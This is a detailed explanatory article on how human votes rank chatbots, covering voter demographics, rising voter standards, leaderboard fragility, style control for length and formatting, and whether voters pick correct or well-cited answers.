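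Search Engine Land's *Study Disputes “Bing It On” Claim That 2:1 Prefer Bing To Google* reports that 53% of participants preferred Google, 41% preferred Bing and 6% tied. The two engines did about equally well among people who used search terms suggested by Microsoft. People who used popular terms or their own were significantly less likely to prefer Bing. Because participants were randomly assigned to these groups, this is good evidence that the choice of search terms changed the result.

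In Microsoft's *Challenging the Challenge to the Bing It On Challenge*, the company's psychologist Matt Wallaert replied that it is hard to think of a search when you don't need to find anything. The suggested searches came from topics trending on Bing because visitors would probably have heard of them. If the suggestions did favor Bing, he wrote, it might be because Bing was better at current news. That is plausible, and it would be an example of the mix effect, since a list full of news favors the engine that is better at news, even if nobody planned it.

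People in Microsoft's first study also wrote their own searches, and they preferred Bing, so the choice of searches doesn't explain why Ayres and colleagues got such a different result. But Microsoft used an online research panel in a controlled test, while Ayres and colleagues used Mechanical Turk workers on a website covered in Bing branding. Google's results may also have improved between the two studies, as Microsoft suggested at the time. Any of these differences could have contributed, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

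### Who votes

Scale AI accepts votes only from verified users and allows each person one account. It doesn't explain in its report how people come to join the app. But it took users' education levels from their résumés, which chatbot users don't usually provide, so many voters may have applied to work for the company.

These voters are young and well educated. Their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. Scale AI reports that 88.6% have a college degree, but it counts students who are still enrolled. Most vote only occasionally, and people who made fewer than 20 comparisons together account for 95.3% of the total. Votes on Chatbot Arena were more concentrated. In the data that Chen and colleagues analysed, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes.

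HUMAINE was designed to test whether such differences matter. Petrova and colleagues recruited people from 22 groups defined by country combined with age, ethnicity or politics, and paid them £9 an hour. Everyone sent at least three messages, and each message went to both models. The researchers then weighted the results to match census figures.

Rankings varied most with voters' age. Among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Older people also judged slightly more comparisons to be ties.

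Some of this movement is probably chance. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model, and many lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But chance should affect all three kinds of group about equally, so it can't easily explain why age moved the ranks about twice as far as politics or ethnicity did.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a later update covering 51 models and data up to June 2026, reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judge. Even so, DeepSeek's models rank three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus models rank three to four places higher in the UK.

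Both can be true because a tiny difference between groups can move a model several places. Suppose two models are level in one country, and in another country 52% of people prefer the first. Knowing someone's country would barely help you predict their vote. But a 52% preference corresponds to a lead of 14 rating points, which would span more than five places among the top fifteen models on Arena's text leaderboard if their scores were evenly spaced.

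Knowing more about the individual hasn't made choices much easier to predict either. Prolific tried to predict each person's choice from features of the two conversations, such as length, structure and flattery, and its accuracy levelled off at about 66%. When it gave an AI judge the person's own earlier explanations, accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. Some of the remaining 34% of choices may reflect stable personal taste, and some may be choices people would make differently on another day. Prolific can't yet tell these apart because it hasn't asked the same people to judge the same answers twice.

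Whether votes support a claim about the general public depends on who voted as well as how many people did. A system that wins 55% of votes from people under 35 and 45% from everyone else would win 53% overall on a site where 80% of voters are under 35. In a population where 30% of people are under 35, it would win 48%. Another million votes from the same site would make the 53% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 48%.

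### Voters became harder to please

People's standards can change even when the systems they judge stay the same. Chen and colleagues designed their study to test this, and found that voters pressed "both are bad" more often during 2024. From the Chatbot Arena log, they kept the 1,260,967 blind votes between models that hadn't changed. These were dated releases that their developers promised not to alter and open models with fixed weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior). The votes ran from May 2023 to August 2024 and covered 2,231 pairs of models.

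The researchers compared each pair of models only with itself at different dates, because a change in which models were on the site could otherwise have looked like a change in the voters. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

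Harder questions, unannounced changes to the models, a redesigned website or different voters could each have produced this pattern. Chen and colleagues tested each explanation by repeating the analysis on votes it should have affected less.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | Easy, single-message prompts in English | 1.30 |
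| Changes to the models | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic releases | 1.41 |
| Changes to the models | Open models with fixed weights | 2.12 |
| Changes to the website | Within periods between page changes | 1.03 |
| Different voters | Same voter, over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Same voter and same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |

The rise appeared in every row. People who started voting later also arrived with higher standards. With each month, new voters' first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". Voters were not harsher right after a comparison that included a strong model, so the change doesn't look like a brief reaction to a good answer.

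The most likely explanation is that people got used to better AI and came to expect more. Across the whole site, the average model in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%).

This evidence has gaps. The log has no text, so the questions may have become harder in ways that its labels don't capture. It identifies voters by network address, which several people may share. It also doesn't record which other AI systems people had used, and it can't show whether they demanded better answers or had become better at spotting faults.

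The choice between A and B was much steadier. In 2024, when people cast more than 90% of these votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes changed by an estimated 0.00 percentage points a month, with a margin of error of at most 1.9 points either way over the 7.4 months of data. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same months. The evidence for stability comes from 2024, because the stronger model's share fell during 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of early models. The 2024 estimate is also an average, so it could hide opposite changes in different pairs of models.

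One reason for the difference is that people need a remembered standard to call an answer bad, but not to say which of two answers is better. A voter who rates answer A 6 out of 10 and answer B 5 will call both bad if their standard rises to 7, but will still think A is better.

When voters' standards rise, the stronger model's share of decisive votes can change, because pairs now rated "both are bad" drop out of the count. For example, the stronger model might win 42 of 63 decisive votes, or 67%, before 12 of those 63 votes become "both are bad". If it would have won 8 of the 12, it now has 34 wins out of 51, which is still 67%. If it would have won all 12, it has 30 out of 51, or 59%. The share therefore stays steady only if the lost votes would have split much like the remaining ones, as they seem to have done in 2024.

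A study that reports how many answers people found acceptable should give the date, because voters' standards can rise. To compare its figure with an earlier one, the study needs to include some unchanged models from the earlier round. Chen and colleagues tested this method on 18 models, using votes on other pairs to estimate how much standards had risen. After they subtracted that estimate, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. Win rates also need a date, because they depend on the competing chatbots. A chatbot that beat 60% of those available in 2023 would beat a much smaller share of those available in 2026.

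### How few votes can decide first place

Even with the questions, voters and dates fixed, first place can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, a team from MIT and IBM looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Because checking every set would take far too long, the team estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated all the scores to confirm that the order had changed.

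Removing two out of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. The same study also tested Vision Arena (image questions), Webdev Arena (web design) and Search Arena (web search).

| Platform | Judges | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
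| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In both Chatbot Arena votes, one of the two GPT-4 versions lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have a large effect in the Bradley–Terry model because each vote moves the scores roughly in proportion to how surprising it is. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win differs from the prediction by 0.05 and a loss by 0.95, so the loss moves the score roughly 19 times as much.

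The team chose these votes because removing them would affect the ranking most. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that the two GPT-4 versions were nearly level, and it doesn't suggest that a model in fortieth place could have been first. Arena also has far more votes now, so the number that would have to be removed to change the leader would be different today.

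On some platforms, one model was the sole leader even after the ranking allowed for statistical uncertainty, but it lost that position when a small share of votes was removed. Error margins don't fully guard against this because they measure how much the scores might vary if a similar crowd voted again, rather than how much they depend on a few unusual votes in the data already collected.

The researchers suggest that MT-bench held up better because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also had only six models, and a leader with a wide margin is harder to overturn whoever the judges are. The researchers also tested basketball results, which don't depend on voters' preferences, and found that removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games (0.015%) was enough to change the top-rated team. A ranking of close competitors is fragile even when every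 result is correct, so a leaderboard that puts near-equal models in a shared top group is more informative than one that names a single winner.

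## How much of a vote is due to length, formatting and wording?

When two models are nearly level, a small advantage in presentation can decide which one ranks first. Longer answers tend to win. In Scale AI's app, answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of comparisons, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a small arena for chatbots trained by AI agents, and the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes.

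Those figures don't show that people vote for length itself. Strong models may happen to write long answers, or the longer answer may cover something the shorter one leaves out. Style control, the usual statistical remedy, can correct for the first possibility but not the second.

### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

Style control adds length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model, so that each system's score is an estimate with those features held equal. For a vote between an answer from A and an answer from B, the formula becomes:

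log-odds that A wins = (βA − βB) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The two betas are the systems' strengths on the logarithmic scale, equal to ln a and ln b in the plain model. The differences between the two answers in this vote are z₁ for length, z₂ for headers, z₃ for bold text and z₄ for lists. Each gamma is the change in log-odds associated with a one-unit increase in the corresponding z, and it is the same for every system. If the answers match on all four features, every z is zero and the model reduces to the plain Bradley–Terry model.

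The length difference is relative:

z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Comparing an answer of 520 tokens with one of 500 gives 20 / 1,020, or 0.02. Comparing 40 tokens with 20 gives 20 / 60, or 0.33, because the 20 extra tokens are a much larger share of the combined length. The other three features use the same formula. The analyst then rescales each z so that one unit is one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical difference across all the votes. A computer then fits the betas and gammas together, again by searching for the values that make the observed votes most probable.

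A small example shows what the extra terms do. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and A usually writes more.

| | Votes | A wins | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 80 | 52 | 65% |
| A's answer is shorter | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All votes | 100 | 60 | 60% |

A leads by 70 points in the plain model. Now let z be +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. A's log-odds are 0.62 when its answer is longer (first row) and −0.41 when it is shorter (second row). The gap in strength is the midpoint of these two values, 0.11, and gamma is half the distance between them, 0.51. A's lead shrinks to 19 points, so A would win about 53% of votes if both answers were the same length.

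This works because A's answer is sometimes the shorter one. If A's answers were always longer than B's, these votes alone couldn't separate A's strength from the effect of its longer answers. We would have to estimate gamma from other pairs of models and assume that extra length helps A exactly as much as it helps the other models.

### What Arena found in 2024 and 2025

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced the method to Chatbot Arena in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024). LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why Claude models ranked lower than many users expected from their own experience.

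Length mattered most, with a gamma of 0.249. An answer that was longer by one standard deviation had 28% better odds, which moves an even contest from 50% to 56%. The gammas for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold (0.019) each correspond to a shift of less than one percentage point. But when the researchers left length out of the model, the gamma for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers contain more lists, so a model with only one of these features attributes the other's effect to it.

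With all four features in the statistical model, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the adjustment. A language model labelled each chatbot's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but after the adjustment for length and formatting, the gamma for a very positive tone was 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. Emoji made almost no difference. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

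Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to "roast" them and are disappointed when it stays polite. Negative answers can also have faults unrelated to tone. In the example on LMArena's old blog, the chatbot tells the user that a detail in their riddle was unnecessary, then gets the riddle wrong by saying that a girl with one sister has seven. A voter who rejected that answer may have done so because of the mistake rather than the tone.

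Arena's text leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025. Arena turned it off by default on its search leaderboard that August, after noticing that style has different effects there. Answers with web search also have other visible features, such as citations, which *Search Arena* (2025) added to the same regression.

The weights can also differ between text arenas. Huang and colleagues fitted Arena's formula to their own votes in October 2026, in two rounds a week or two apart.

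| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes, so the apparent sharp drop in the effect of bold text between them could be chance. The difference from Arena on lists is less likely to be chance, because Arena's figure of 0.031 lies outside the margin of error in both rounds. A site that copied Arena's 2024 weights instead of estimating its own would have corrected mainly for length and largely ignored lists.

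### What 137,293 French votes add

The most detailed study of presentation uses votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. Zilinskas and colleagues, one of whom works for the site, used 137,293 decisive votes on French-language conversations to score 116 models. Some people kept chatting after they voted, so the researchers rebuilt each answer as it looked when the person voted. They also left out any hidden reasoning.

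They measured thirteen features, covering length, formatting, readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. One measure of variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, falls as an answer gets longer because words like "the" and "of" repeat. The researchers therefore also slid a 50-word window through each answer, calculated the ratio at each position and took the average, which is almost unrelated to length.

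Their joint model is a regression on all thirteen features, fitted to the 127,092 votes that had every measurement. The table shows how the odds of winning change when an answer is one standard deviation above its rival on a single feature.

| Feature | Change in odds | An even contest becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
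| Headers | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Code blocks | +2.4% | 50.6% |
| Lists | +1.7% | 50.4% |

An 11% increase in the odds raises the probability of winning by much less than 11 percentage points. Even odds of 1 to 1 become 1.11 to 1, which is a probability of 1.11 / 2.11, or 52.6%. The effect in the last row is too small to distinguish from zero.

These figures can't be compared with Arena's, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference between two answers rather than the relative difference. The figures also depend on which other features the statistical model includes. Bold text is associated with 27.0% better odds of winning when tested alone, 19.0% when the other formatting features are included, and 11.0% when length and language are added as well. Even so, the estimates for bold text and vocabulary variety changed less than those for the other features.

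Extra length helped more when answers were short. Among answers shorter than the median, a longer answer had 44.6% better odds of winning the vote, which would raise an even chance to 59%. Among longer answers, the odds improved by only 6.3%. This may be because short answers often leave out something the reader wanted and long ones seldom do, though people might also tire of reading.

Vocabulary variety is the hardest feature to interpret. An answer that names chlorophyll and the red pigments will usually score higher on variety than one that repeats "the leaves change colour", but it also contains more information. The association with votes remained when the researchers removed common function words (+11.7%) and capitalised words such as names (+13.3%), but they warn that it may reflect how specific an answer is rather than how well it is written.

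Individual votes are still not easy to predict from these features. A model that used only formatting correctly classified 63.5% of the votes it was fitted to. Adding length and language raised that to 64.2%.

The ranking changed far more. With all thirteen features held equal, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and Mistral Large 2512 fell 33, while GPT-5.3 rose 43. Small advantages can shift the ranking this much because a model's style is the same in every comparison. A model one standard deviation above its rivals in bold text, headers and length would gain about 43 points, more than the 34-point spread among the top fifteen models on Arena's text leaderboard.

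Rankings on Compar:IA's live leaderboard, which uses a narrower adjustment by default, also changed greatly when style control was turned off. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked first with style control and 47th without it, while Mistral Medium 2508 ranked 28th with it and second without it.

### Bold text mattered less in longer conversations

About 89% of the votes came after a single question. In the joint model, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning those votes, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 53.7%. When the user had sent at least two messages before voting, the odds were 3.1% higher, which would raise a 50% chance to 50.8%. The corresponding increase for vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%, and that drop could be due to chance.

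Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text and headers help readers by showing them where to look, and that this help may matter most when voters have little else to go on. After several exchanges, voters have also seen whether each model follows instructions and how it responds to a correction. In a meta-analysis of 103 studies that the researchers cite, such visual signals helped people learn from teaching materials, but the help did not depend on how much the learners already knew.

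The comparison can't show that longer conversations caused the change, because users choose whether to continue. Someone who wants a quick summary may vote and leave, while someone with a complicated legal problem may ask a follow-up, and these people could have valued bold text differently from the start. People may also continue because neither first answer was clearly better. Letting the effect of formatting vary by subject barely changed the pattern, but the two groups could differ in many other ways.

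### Bias, or part of a good answer?

So far, the evidence shows that presentation and winning go together. There are two quite different reasons why they might.

Presentation may sway voters regardless of an answer's content, or better answers may also be better laid out. A model that correctly identifies three cases and an important deadline in a tax question can list the cases separately and put the deadline in bold. A weaker model that hasn't separated the cases may produce a single unformatted paragraph. Answer quality is then a confounder, because it affects both the formatting and the vote. LMSYS gave a similar example in 2024, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

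Suppose A leads B by 60 points before style control and by 20 points after it. If the formatting merely swayed people, the 40 points removed were bias and the fair lead is 20. If the formatting came with better content, those 40 points reflected real quality and the fair lead is 60. The fair lead could also be anywhere in between. The votes would look the same in every case, so collecting more of them would make both figures more precise without showing which to use.

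Including a term for each model doesn't solve this, because the term only accounts for some models being stronger overall. The same model answers some questions better than others, and its better answers may be the ones with more structure.

The French data suggest that voters favour formatting partly because it suits the task. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% better odds when the request was for code, but 6.1% worse odds when it was for a piece of writing. A general liking for visual formatting should have favoured code blocks in both cases. The association with bold text seems to depend less on the task, since it was positive in eight of the nine kinds examined, all except translation. These breakdowns are tentative because they rely on a rough keyword classifier that nobody has validated.

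Studies of other material suggest that adjusting votes for length can help in some cases and do harm in others. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer but didn't score higher on the qualities that matter for safety, so style control would probably have helped. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer answer was also the better one in 99.3% of pairs, because the answers made to be better were also longer. Adjusting those votes for length would have removed nearly all the quality difference the test was meant to detect.

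People's taste for length also seems to be partly genuine, since it fits what they ask for. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings of chatbot answers by 1,396 people, who had first said in a survey how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. Length and formatting, which were not in the survey, were linked to ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the surveyed qualities. But people whose written comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the comments came from earlier conversations.

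Adjusting for loading time can hide real differences in answer quality. Scale AI found that slower answers won more often and added loading time to its style controls. With that control alone, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from second place to seventh. Scale AI suggested that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But the model may also have used the time to write a better answer, in which case the control wrongly lowered its rank.

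Even a successful style adjustment accounts only for the features it measures. Between the two rounds of RSI Arena, one chatbot's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The adjustment should have removed any benefit from length itself, but the chatbot's style-controlled score still went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's reference model to 35 behind. The chatbot may have improved in other ways during its extra training, or its longer answers may have contained things voters wanted that a single length coefficient can't represent.

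### Do the adjusted rankings agree better with benchmarks?

If style control removes bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better than the unadjusted one with tests of what the models can do. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with seven benchmarks. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. "Full control" includes length and language as well as formatting.

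| Benchmark | Models | Unadjusted | Formatting control | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
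| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Formatting control lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On the Epoch index, the largest comparison, the drop was 0.014, and the data were compatible with anything from a drop of 0.079 to a rise of 0.054. The seven results are not independent, because the benchmarks share many of the same models and all test the same pair of rankings.

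The benchmarks are also an imperfect standard for this purpose because they mostly cover science, mathematics and programming, while a French visitor may have wanted a cover letter. A ranking could become a fairer guide to how well models write cover letters without agreeing more closely with the benchmarks. The Epoch comparison also did not include GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, two of the models that moved furthest on the live leaderboard.

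The researchers also compared the rankings with Arena's, which come from another set of human votes. Formatting control raised the correlation slightly in all four comparisons, but these increases could again be due to chance. These tests don't support the common assumption that the adjusted ranking is more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings so that readers can see how much a model's position depends on the adjustment.

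### What happens when the text stays the same

A coding error on Compar:IA created something close to the missing experiment, although it changed how quickly answers appeared rather than their formatting. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that from March 2026 the site sometimes reused an answer that the same model had already given to the same question, to save money. The site chose at random whether a visitor got a stored answer or a fresh one. It was supposed to release stored answers gradually so that they looked freshly written, but the error shortened the pauses. Half of the stored answers appeared in full within 0.3 seconds, usually while the rival answer was still being written.

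Drawing an answer from storage lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote by about 26 percentage points in a sample of 1,005 votes. The researchers also found 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when they appeared gradually on the screen and when they appeared all at once. These texts won 57% of the time when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once.

Voters could also attach reasons to their choice, and they criticized the content rather than the display. When the identical text appeared all at once, they were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Voters can therefore cite a fault in the content when only the display has changed.

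Many of the repeated questions were simple, such as asking for the capital of France, and ten questions supplied 62% of the answers that entered the draw. But the penalty was at least as large for long answers. The study also casts doubt on Scale AI's explanation for its slow winners. When congestion delayed answers that were already appearing on screen, they won no more often, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points from doubling the wait.

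For formatting, the closest equivalent uses an AI judge. In examples from *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), GPT-4 chose answer B over answer A, then chose A once bold text or lists were added to it. In one example, B was the more rigorous solution to a mathematics problem. Formatting alone can therefore reverse GPT-4's verdict, but people may be more or less easily swayed.

Length is much harder to isolate, because adding words usually adds content. In an experiment with multiple-choice and short-answer questions described by UC Irvine (2025), people had more confidence in a chatbot's answer when the explanation was longer, even if the extra length didn't make the answer more accurate. But the experiment measured confidence in one answer, not a choice between two. In *JudgmentBench*, 12 of the annotators returned to compare the best answers with new, longer rivals, but the results still couldn't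 separate a bias towards length from a response to the added content.

When a language model rewrites an answer to change one feature, it may also make other changes, such as correcting the spelling. *RATE* (2024) accounts for this by having the model rewrite the answer again to change the feature back, then comparing the two rewrites, which both have the corrections. The paper applied this method to reward models, which learn to predict human preferences and help train chatbots. Its results suggest that much of these models' apparent preference for length is an artefact of cruder comparisons.

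Bold text, headers and lists are easier to change without changing the words. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, and in 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such trials. If half the voters saw an answer with bold text and half saw the same words without it, the difference between the two win rates would be the effect of the bold text. Researchers would also have to test what each group understood to learn whether the bold text misled voters or helped them find what they needed.

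## Do people choose the correct answer?

The parent who asked about red leaves chose the answer with the botanical mistake. To find out how often this happens, a study needs to record people's choices and separately check whether the answers are correct. Few studies do both, and those that do differ in who the judges were, what they could look up, and how strict the check was.

### Do voters notice whether a citation supports the claim?

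A chatbot that searches the web can attach a source to each claim. Researchers can then check an answer by comparing each claim with the page it cites, without deciding whether the claim is true.

For *Search Arena*, a team at UC Berkeley collected 12,652 votes on such answers between March and May 2025. Anyone could take part, and the site's 11,650 users asked their own questions. For about 800 of the conversations, the team used a language model to split each answer into claims and label the page cited for each claim as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant. The team then added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley–Terry model, just as style control adds length.

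Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. With either coefficient, a one-unit advantage would raise an even chance of winning to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no detectable effect.

The irrelevant citations were often hard to spot. In some cases the cited page covered a related topic, and in others the claim went slightly beyond the page's content. To notice the problem, a voter would have had to open the page and compare it with the answer, which the site did not require.

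A claim can also be false even when its cited source supports it. The blanket story about autumn leaves could cite a children's website that contains the same mistake, and a true claim can come with a link that doesn't support it. The coefficients therefore measure whether people prefer properly sourced answers, which only partly shows whether they prefer correct ones.

In another experiment by the same team, voters on the general text arena compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search against the same model without it, and the site hid the search version's citations. Overall the vote was nearly even, with 143 for the search version and 156 for the other. But voters preferred the search version on factual questions, so the reason must lie in the text itself. It may be accuracy, or that answers based on a search contain more exact dates and figures, which look accurate whether or not they are.

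*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for questions about scientific research, such as "What are the current challenges in characterizing large RNA molecules for therapeutic development?" The first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The site later opened to the public. A language model again checked the citations.

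| Citations in the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Total number | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant | 0.27 | −0.154 (irrelevant and contradicting combined) |
| Contradicting the claim | No detectable effect | Included above |

SciArena's voters rewarded citations that supported the claim and penalised those that didn't. Their expertise probably helped, because a researcher who already knows a cited paper can tell that it doesn't support the claim without opening it. Someone asking about an unfamiliar subject has to follow the link.

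SciArena's task also differed from Search Arena's. SciArena gave both models the same 30 or so passages from scientific papers, so neither could win by finding more sources, and it removed bold text and lists from the answers. People who ask about the literature presumably want to use the references, whereas many of Search Arena's visitors wanted a recommendation or an explanation.

The two sites differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap is due to expertise. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted citations. SciArena put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, so its negative coefficient could mostly reflect dislike of the contradicting ones. Showing the same answers to both groups of voters would be a cleaner test of the effect of expertise.

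*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what these experts liked. It reanalyses 12,249 SciArena votes and 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, in which annotators with PhD-level training judged answers to research questions. Annotators for both datasets had access to the cited sources.

The researchers separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured with a formula from information theory:

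diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one paper four times has a diversity of 0, while one that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2, because every share is a quarter. The table shows how an answer's chance of winning changed when it scored one standard deviation higher than the other answer on one measure, with the other measures held equal.

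| Measure | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Number of citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Mismatches between the text and the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 points |

People preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations. SciArena's own analysis found a small positive coefficient for number of citations, but it didn't control for diversity, and answers that cite more papers usually have more citations. When diversity is held equal, many of the extra citations are probably repeats, and a paragraph with the same reference after every sentence is tiresome to read.

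The penalty for mismatches is the most relevant to correctness. A mismatch occurs when, for example, the text cites source 7 but the reference list ends at 6. Readers can see this without opening any of the sources, and they marked answers down for it. Hou and colleagues didn't test whether the cited papers supported the claims. They also warn that experts take shortcuts when judging citations.

### Medical answers that people couldn't check

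Citations give readers sources to check, but participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) had only the question and one answer. The study appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025, but its AI answers came from GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT.

The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four doctors judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Based on their judgments, 56% of the AI answers counted as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

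One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Both answers sound reasonable to someone with no medical training.

Three experiments had 100 participants each. In the second, participants imagined that they were the patient and rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. They saw only one answer per question, so they never chose between two.

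| Average rating | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

On the first three measures, the high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers, and the low-accuracy ones scored about the same as the doctors'. The differences in willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance. Length doesn't explain the higher scores, since all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words.

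Participants trusted the high-accuracy answers only 0.20 points more than the low-accuracy ones. As a rough estimate, if people voted for whichever answer they trusted more, and the ratings varied independently as much as they did here, people would choose the high-accuracy answer about 56% of the time.

An answer was labelled "low accuracy" even if three doctors said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers may have been vague or incomplete rather than wrong. The grading also wasn't blind. Shekar and colleagues found that doctors who knew which answers came from AI rated them as less accurate than the human ones, while six other doctors who didn't know found no significant difference. Participants who rated the AI answers as highly as the doctors' were therefore not clearly mistaken. Hedrih (2025) also points out in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated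 medical advice* that the human answers were voluntary forum posts and probably not the doctors' best work.

A newer study, *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026), isolates correctness much better because it changed only the advice. The researchers wrote pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both conversations in a pair had the same symptoms, similar questions and the same correct diagnosis. One ended with the treatment in clinical guidelines, and the other with a treatment common in India that the guidelines advise against, such as antibiotics for the cold or an injection for the headache.

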